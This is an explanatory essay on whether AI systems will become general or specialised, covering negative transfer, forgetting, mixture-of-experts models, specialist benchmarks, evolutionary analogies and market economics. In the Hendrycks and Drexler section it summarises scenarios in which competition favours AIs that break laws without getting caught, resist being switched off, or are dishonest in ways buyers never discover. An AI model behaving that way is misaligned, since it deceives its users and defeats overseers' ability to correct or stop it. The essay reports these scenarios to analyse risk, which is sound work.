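Training a model on two tasks together can make it worse at each than training on that task alone, which is called negative transfer. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A alone moves w to 1, where the error on A is zero. Training on B alone moves w to −1, where the error on B is zero. Training on both equally moves w to 0, where the error on each task is 1.

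Suppose the model has a second parameter and its input identifies the task. It can then use one parameter for each task and make no errors on either. The tasks conflicted because they had to share a single parameter. If they had needed nearly the same value of w, training on both might even have improved performance on each, because examples of either task would have helped to estimate that value.

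Something similar happens in real language models. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence followed from another fell from 71.8% with seven languages to 67.7% with 100. Languages with little text gained at first from sharing a model with related ones, but after a point the competition for the model's limited capacity outweighed the benefit. A somewhat larger model trained on 30 languages did as well as the original with seven, but one trained on 100 was still behind even with extra capacity.

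Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found a similar pattern with different kinds of data in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). In small models, learning one kind of data could interfere with learning another, but the interference faded as models grew. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on both speech and text did better than separate models for each.

In these experiments, there was a trade-off at a fixed model size, but increasing the size reduced or removed it. This doesn't fit the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that dividing a budget among n tasks leaves each with only 1/n of it, because a model with 100 languages didn't have just a hundredth of its ability in each. But larger models cost more, so the trade-off at a fixed size still gives a company that needs only one language a reason to prefer a small specialised model.

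Developers can also give a model more capacity without a matching increase in computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each fragment of text to one or a few of them. Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each fragment. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion on any one fragment. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer, whose work Goldfeder and colleagues cite, reported that their version of the design trained up to seven times as fast as a standard model with the same computing resources.

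Goldfeder and colleagues regard routing as an acknowledgement that breadth requires specialisation. The design does support their view that different work benefits from different parameters. But when Mistral's researchers checked which experts Mixtral used for different subjects, they saw no obvious pattern, although the word "experts" suggests specialists in fields such as law or chemistry. The experts also train together and share the rest of the network. So a system can divide its work internally without containing a separate specialist for each human profession, and there may be no good way to extract a chemistry specialist and sell it as a separate product.

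### Forgetting

A network can also lose an ability when it trains on a new task. If the model with one parameter learns task A and then trains only on task B, w moves from 1 to −1, and the error on A rises from 0 to 4, because training on B doesn't penalize errors on A. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen when developers fine-tune a general model for a particular job.

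Forgetting can happen without a trade-off, much as unused abilities decayed in Lenski's bacteria. A common remedy is to keep mixing examples of the old task into the new training. This lets a network with enough capacity for both tasks keep the old ability while acquiring the new one. With too little capacity, training can at best find a compromise between the tasks, as it did when the one-parameter model settled at 0.

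How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. The model either imitated example answers or learned by reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training reinforces the successful ones. When both methods had reached a similar level on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning tends to find solutions closer to what the model already did.

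Someone who had seen only models trained by imitation might have thought that a model could not gain the new ability without losing others, as with the bacteria that adapted to heat through one kind of mutation.

A developer can also use a cruder solution: save a copy of the model before fine-tuning it and keep both. No ability is lost, but there are two models to store, and a person or a program has to decide which one to use.

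### Specialists against general models

OpenAI compared a specialist model with a general one in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The specialist, o1-ioi, was a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming and hand-designed strategies for choosing which solutions to submit. It scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, placing it at about the 49th percentile of contestants. A later general model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems without the hand-designed strategies and with the same limit on submissions, enough for a gold medal.

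But o3 was a newer model with more training than o1-ioi, so the two did not have equal training budgets. Specialising made o1-ioi better at programming contests than the o1 model it came from, but the next general model, o3, improved by more than the specialist had gained. A company deciding whether to build a specialist therefore has to consider how soon a general model will overtake it, as well as how large its initial lead will be.

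General models have also done very well in advanced mathematics. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for research mathematics, attempted the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems. Epoch issued a corrected set of problems in June. In September, GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 97.6% on the corrected set, according to QbitAI. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the problems were different and Astra came later. But a specialist could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher than Astra on the corrected set, so any larger advantage would have to show up on harder problems or in lower costs.

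Protein structure prediction is a much better example of the case for specialized AI systems. Proteins are chains of chemical units that fold into complicated shapes, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of units. Google DeepMind designed and trained it specifically for this task, and researchers who need to predict a structure still use AlphaFold or similar programs rather than a chatbot.

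Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish between engineers' knowledge of a domain and a system's specialization in it. They accept that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good system for predicting how they fold. But they think the system will still benefit from being trained only on proteins.

AlphaFold's history is mixed evidence for this trade-off. In 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. They reported that it was more accurate than leading tools made specially for some of those jobs. AlphaFold 3 is still a specialist compared with a chatbot, but it is broader than the tools it beat. A system can evidently be too narrow as well as too broad, and the best breadth depends on how much learning one task helps with the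 others. Learning about one kind of molecule helps with another because they all obey the same chemistry, but learning to do laundry would help much less.

Specialized systems also still lead in chess. Stockfish, a free chess engine, can beat any human player while running on an ordinary computer. General language models play much less well. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for such models on Kaggle, Google's platform for AI competitions, but it played far below the standard of a good engine. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence of how well the latest ones could play. But a chess engine can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a few sentences about one, so it would be hard for a language model to play as well at the same cost.

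The method that produces a chess specialist can be quite general. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning procedure to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go. Each network started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that such methods succeed by exploiting structure that the games share. Even so, the engineers didn't need a new theory of learning for each game, so they could make new specialists of this kind relatively easily.

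Specialist systems seem to have kept their lead where the task has little in common with the rest of what a language model learns, and where they can use a method that needs much less computation. Programming contests and mathematics problems draw on reading, reasoning and written explanations that a general model needs anyway, while working with a list of atomic coordinates doesn't. This is only a guess from four examples, but it fits the training experiments, in which tasks helped each other if they had something in common and competed otherwise.

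### Does a model with tools count as one system?

A general model can send a chess position to Stockfish and report the reply, or send a protein sequence to AlphaFold, instead of doing either task itself. The combination would hold a conversation, play better chess than any human and predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does. Whether it counts as one system depends on what we want to know.

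A combination of programs should count if the question is what a machine could do to us or for us. A worker replaced by three programs working together still loses the job. A system that can call on an excellent specialist program is also about as dangerous in that field as one that has the skill itself. Goldfeder and colleagues more or less accept this when they make an exception for systems that specialise internally. It makes little difference to the user whether the specialist is inside the network or on another computer.

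Combining a language model with Stockfish shouldn't count as showing that one learned mind can have every ability at full strength, because neither has gained the other's ability. Krakauer expects AI to develop in this direction. He sees models' use of tools as a sign that they are becoming "a society of minds" rather than converging on a single general ability.

If the machine may use Stockfish, its human opponent must be allowed to use it too, and then both will play almost perfect chess. A broadly superhuman system has to outperform humans, who have used tools throughout their history. Once both sides have the same tools, the machine's advantage has to come from choosing the right tool, asking it the right question and noticing when the answer is wrong.

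Choosing the right problem to give a specialized tool is a general skill. A chess engine given the wrong position will find an excellent move for that position, but the move may be useless in the actual game. Many jobs, such as planning Columbus's expedition, also don't divide into parts that a specialized tool can take over. So a generalist may still have a great deal to do, even if specialists remain the best at every separable task.

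## Whether competition sorts AI systems into niches

A specialist can be the best at a task and still disappear if nobody pays for it. Goldfeder and colleagues expect customers to pick whatever model suits each purpose, which would sort AI systems into niches and produce something like Hoel's tangled bank. But competition can also reduce variety, as it did among web browsers, which Hendrycks (2023) uses in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer once dominated but lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same general-purpose technology as Chrome.

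### Variation, inheritance and selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three.

AI systems vary. A bank, an army and a teenager want different things from a model, and each can adapt one to suit. But engineers make changes they expect to help, whereas mutations are random, so most of the variants that would fail are never built. Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. If nearly everyone used copies of one model, selection would have little variation to act on. Hendrycks describes a case like this in a hopeful story about a trustworthy company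 whose algorithm dominates the market, so that its researchers' intentions shape almost every advanced AI. He considers this scenario highly improbable.

Inheritance in AI is less like inheritance in biology. Selection needs only some resemblance between versions, which developers provide by reusing code, data and often the trained network itself. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) describes how designs and training methods persist and change through a lineage of research papers and software. But nothing keeps the branches of this lineage apart. A bat can't borrow an improvement from a dolphin's sonar, whereas researchers who saw the transformer succeed at translation soon used it for images, speech and proteins. A specialist design can therefore lose its advantage once rivals read about it, making it harder for different kinds of AI to keep separate niches.

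Selection happens too, since people keep some systems and abandon others. Hannun says that researchers apply an "implicit fitness function" when they decide which designs to pursue, and he worries that following trends leaves them stuck at poor local optima. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison than natural selection. Breeders produced greyhounds and bloodhounds from one species because they wanted specialised dogs, but they could have bred for a good all-round dog instead.

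Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait, w is the number of descendants, and a bar marks an average. In the last term, Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its descendants. The covariance term is the effect of selection. The last term covers any change between parent and descendant, including deliberate changes by an engineer.

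Suppose one model handles ten languages and has three descendants, while another handles two languages and has one descendant. The two models average six languages. If every descendant were a copy of its parent, the average would rise to eight, because the broader model has more descendants. If developers instead adapt each descendant to handle only one language, the selection term is still +2, but the term for changes between parent and descendant is −7, so the average drops from six to one.

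In this example, broad models do best as parents, but all their descendants are narrow. The three conditions are met either way, so selection will act on AI systems, but the conditions don't determine whether it will produce generalists, specialists or both.

### What Hendrycks and Drexler expect

Hendrycks expects many AI systems and some specialisation, because several AIs can work in parallel and an army of soldiers, nurses and technicians would probably beat an army of soldiers alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also expects an "ecosystem of competing AIs". But Hendrycks doesn't expect humans to be safe from competition in a niche of their own, because he expects AIs to surpass people on every dimension.

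Hendrycks is mainly concerned with the character of the AIs that spread. In one scenario, a company checks everything its AI does. After months without a mistake, it stops checking to save money, then gives the AI vaguer goals and more power, and competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to earn more. An AI that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an AI to spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends anything.

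*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future with many AI services, each built for a task. Drexler thinks biology is a misleading guide to such systems, because an AI product only has to do its job and doesn't need an animal's general survival skills. Abilities that don't help with the job cost money, so a developer who optimises for the job will remove them. Designing for one task can also limit performance on another, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers.

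The collection would still be general, since it would include services that develop new services and services that coordinate the others. A customer might not be able to tell it from a single superintelligent machine. Drexler therefore sees little practical reason to build one all-purpose agent that improves itself, though he expects somebody will want to.

Drexler also disagrees with Hendrycks about how much power people will hand over to AI. He accepts that speed favours AI control in missile defence and financial trading. For larger decisions, he argues that a system able to make excellent choices could instead suggest excellent options, and a person could pick one quickly. People have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, even though it allows for an almost immediate response.

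Having a person choose among an AI's proposals works if that person can recognise a good one. If the proposals depend on reasoning that nobody has time to check, choosing among them is close to approving whatever the AI puts forward, and a company may well stop paying someone to do it. How far Hendrycks is right about selfish traits also depends on what buyers can see, since they can reject an AI for openly breaking the law but not for dishonesty they never discover. Drexler himself accepts that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages" and that evolutionary pressure could produce dangerous agents.

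*Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* compares Drexler's 2019 forecast with what had happened four years later. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions using one general technology. In his 2019 report, he had claimed that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because it would have no use for the ability. But he had also noted that knowing more about the world improves translation, which is a large part of why unrelated abilities were not stripped out.

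Drexler thought his picture still fit quite well, because developers were adapting general models for particular jobs and getting better, cheaper and more reliable results. "Generality facilitates specialization," he wrote. But he conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and that the new models significantly weakened his argument that putting everything into one system was needlessly complicated. He was wrong about how developers would build the services, but he may still be right that people will mostly use AI in focused roles.

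### Does AI design evolve like a living thing?

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, makes the much bolder claim that AI design obeys the same statistical laws as biological evolution. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 papers. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a system and measure the effect on the system's performance, a little like disabling a gene. In 568 of the ablations, the researchers removed a component altogether. The table compares these with Spiro's figures for mutations in living things.

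| | Harmful | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with a component removed | 68% | 13% |
| Bacteriophage φ6, a virus of bacteria | 72% | 4% |
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 69% | 4% |
| Baker's yeast | 60% | 3% |
| Humans | 55% | 5% |
| Fruit flies | 52% | 3% |

The remaining 19% of removals in AI made almost no difference. After rescaling, the spread of effects closely matched the spreads for fruit flies and yeast. Spiro puts the beneficial share at 1 to 6% across all the organisms he considered. He takes the higher share in AI as a measure of how much better engineers search than blind mutation does.

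The figure probably doesn't measure this. Researchers usually run an ablation to show that a component they added was worth adding, so when performance improves without it, they learn that adding it was a mistake.

There is another reason to doubt the 13%. Spiro collected 140 of the ablations by hand, and none was beneficial. A language model extracted the other 795 from papers, and 15.3% of those were beneficial. Spiro attributes the gap to the language model including substitutions that improved performance, whereas the hand-collected cases were all removals. But the 13% covers only removals. If the 568 removals include the 140 collected by hand, about 17% of the rest must have been beneficial to give that average, so substitutions can't explain the gap. The landmark papers Spiro read may contain fewer useless components than ordinary papers do, or the language model may sometimes have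 misread measures on which a lower score is better, such as error rates.

The biological side of the comparison has problems too. Measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the organisms, so Spiro generated artificial samples for the rest from published summaries. A close match with fruit flies is therefore a match with a curve fitted to fruit fly data. Spiro acknowledges this and puts more weight on the percentages and on the shape parameter, which describes how the harmful effects divide between slight and severe. For AI this parameter is 0.65, which is above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, although Spiro writes that it falls within it. It is also higher than all three of the estimates for animals that he compares it with.

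Even a perfect match might have little to do with evolution. Removing a random part from an airliner would usually do harm and occasionally do great harm. Tests that introduce small faults into ordinary software show a similar lopsided pattern. Spiro accepts that any system built from modules could produce this pattern, and relies on two further resemblances to make the case.

Spiro counted 125 named AI architectures between 2012 and 2024, with bursts in 2017 and 2021, and fitted the running total with an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142. But S-curves are common whenever something spreads through a network of people, and a running total rises smoothly almost regardless of what happens from year to year.

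The other is repeated invention. Spiro lists 14 features that different groups invented three to five times each, much as eyes evolved separately in several kinds of animal. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Attention still had four origins when Spiro counted only groups that shared no authors and worked on different applications. But researchers read one another's papers, and Spiro treats the counts as upper limits.

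The evidence that competition sorts AI systems into niches is mixed. New designs appeared first in vision, then in language, then in audio and in systems that combine several kinds of data. Spiro compares this to animals spreading into empty habitats after a mass extinction. However, transformers became established in language and then moved into vision. If each kind of work needed its own design, transformers shouldn't have done so well in both.

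### Families of open models

Researchers can study inheritance more directly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million of these models and traced which were made from which. Developers make most descendants from a single parent, by fine-tuning it on new data, attaching a small add-on, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Merging two or more models, the nearest thing to sexual reproduction, is much rarer.

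One family began with an IBM language model and had grown to 147 members over five generations. Of the original's 18 direct descendants, 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

Laufer and colleagues measured how alike models were by comparing their labels, such as licence, languages and type of task. Members of a family resembled one another much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent, which suggests that developers are changing their models in the same ways. Under random mutation, the two would be less alike than either was to the parent, because each would drift in its own direction.

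One of these changes is towards specialisation. The large models that start big families tend to be listed with many languages, and their fine-tuned descendants with one or a few, usually including English. The Price equation example has the same pattern of broad parents and narrow offspring. The type of task also changed in 23% of cases, nearly always in a consistent order, such as from text generation towards classification.

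Labels are a weak guide to ability. A model labelled only for English may still read French well if its developer didn't test or record its French. Laufer and colleagues found that a descendant's description is about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of descendants have descriptions that mention automatic generation. Some of the similarity between siblings could therefore come from the software that fills in the labels.

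A trait can evidently spread among AI systems because of the habits of the people who upload them, even if it has nothing to do with performance. In about 15% of cases the licence changed, usually to a more permissive one and sometimes apparently against the terms of the original. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued.

The number of specialised models also doesn't measure how much people use them. Hugging Face leaves out the closed models that people reach through chatbots, and many of the models it hosts may have no users. Still, the most downloaded model on the site when Laufer and colleagues collected their data was a narrow one that detects explicit images. A company that screens large numbers of uploaded pictures doesn't need a system that can also do unrelated tasks.

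### Are general models becoming alike?

Some evidence suggests that general models closely resemble one another, whereas their strengths and weaknesses should diverge if competition were sorting them into niches. Spiro reports a companion study in which three leading language models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77. The models also went wrong on much the same topics that human forecasters had misjudged before ChatGPT existed, so they may have learned the same mistakes from the same human writing.

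Minyoung Huh and colleagues made an early argument for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that as vision and language models improve, the two kinds increasingly match in which things they represent as similar, even though one learns from pictures and the other from text. They proposed that all such models are approaching the same representation of the world. But the measured agreement between the two kinds was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak.

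*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, examined metaphors about time written by 25 models. Most compared time to either a river or a weaver, even though the request has no correct answer that would force the models to agree.

Models that give similar answers may still have different abilities. Two models that both compare time to a river, for example, could differ greatly at chemistry. Convergence among general models also doesn't rule out specialists, and may even encourage them, since a company whose chatbot is much like everyone else's has to compete on price or find customers the others serve badly.

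### What favours a few general models

Ten firms that sell coding assistants have to share the customers, much as the birds on the island had to share a limited supply of seeds. But popular software can become more useful as it spreads, because other developers build tools that work with it and the revenue pays for the next version. This pushes the market towards a few dominant systems, rather than the variety that the shortage of seeds favoured among the birds.

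AI systems are also far easier to copy than animals. When a species enters a new habitat, each new animal has to grow from scratch and learn for itself. Developers can copy a trained model in the time it takes to download a file. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, which can pool their road data so that every car benefits from training on all of it. A company that has paid to train a model in law can offer it to every law firm at the cost of running it.

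A general model can spread its training cost across many uses. Suppose one costs $1 billion to train and serves 100 occupations equally well, so each occupation's share is $10 million. Training a specialist model from scratch for $50 million would cost five times that share. With these invented numbers, the specialist is cheaper only if the general model serves fewer than 20 occupations.

A single model is convenient as well. A small business can use it for letters, accounts and its website without comparing a dozen products.

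### What favours specialists

A specialized model is often much cheaper to run than a general one. Suppose a general model costs one cent per question, and a developer can spend $30,000 adapting a small model to handle one kind of question equally well for 0.2 cents. The small model saves 0.8 cents per question, so it recovers the $30,000 after 3.75 million questions. That would take more than ten years for a clinic that asks 1,000 questions a day, but about nine hours for a company that handles ten million a day.

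The size of a market therefore affects whether it can support a specialist, much as a small island may not have enough food for a species that eats only one kind of seed. The price of the general model matters too. If competition cut it to 0.3 cents, the small model would need to answer 30 million questions to pay for itself, and the clinic would not invest in it.

Speed can matter more than price. A car that has to brake for a child can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so it needs a model small enough to run on board. Its designers would give up abilities that driving doesn't require, such as writing poetry, to make the model respond a tenth of a second faster.

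Private data is a good reason to run separate installations of a model, but only sometimes a reason to build a narrower one. A bank's records of past fraud could make its own model better at spotting fraud than any system trained on public text, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records to an outside company. But a general model can often read the relevant records when someone asks it a question, without extra training, and the hospital could run a copy of a general model on its own computers.

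Regulation could favour either specialised or general systems. A program that looks for tumours in one kind of scan is easier to test than a chatbot that might say anything about any illness, so a rule that requires approval for each use gives the narrow program an advantage. But a rule that imposes the same large expense on every developer favours companies that can spread it over many products.

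Most of these pressures act on the version of a model that people use, while the savings from shared training act on the model it was adapted from. Both can operate at once, which would explain why Hugging Face has families in which thousands of narrower models derive from one broad model. Such specialists would be less independent of one another than species are. A tumour detector and a fraud detector adapted from the same general model may share a fault that neither developer introduced, even though they do different jobs. Hendrycks points out that farmers plant several varieties of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole crop.
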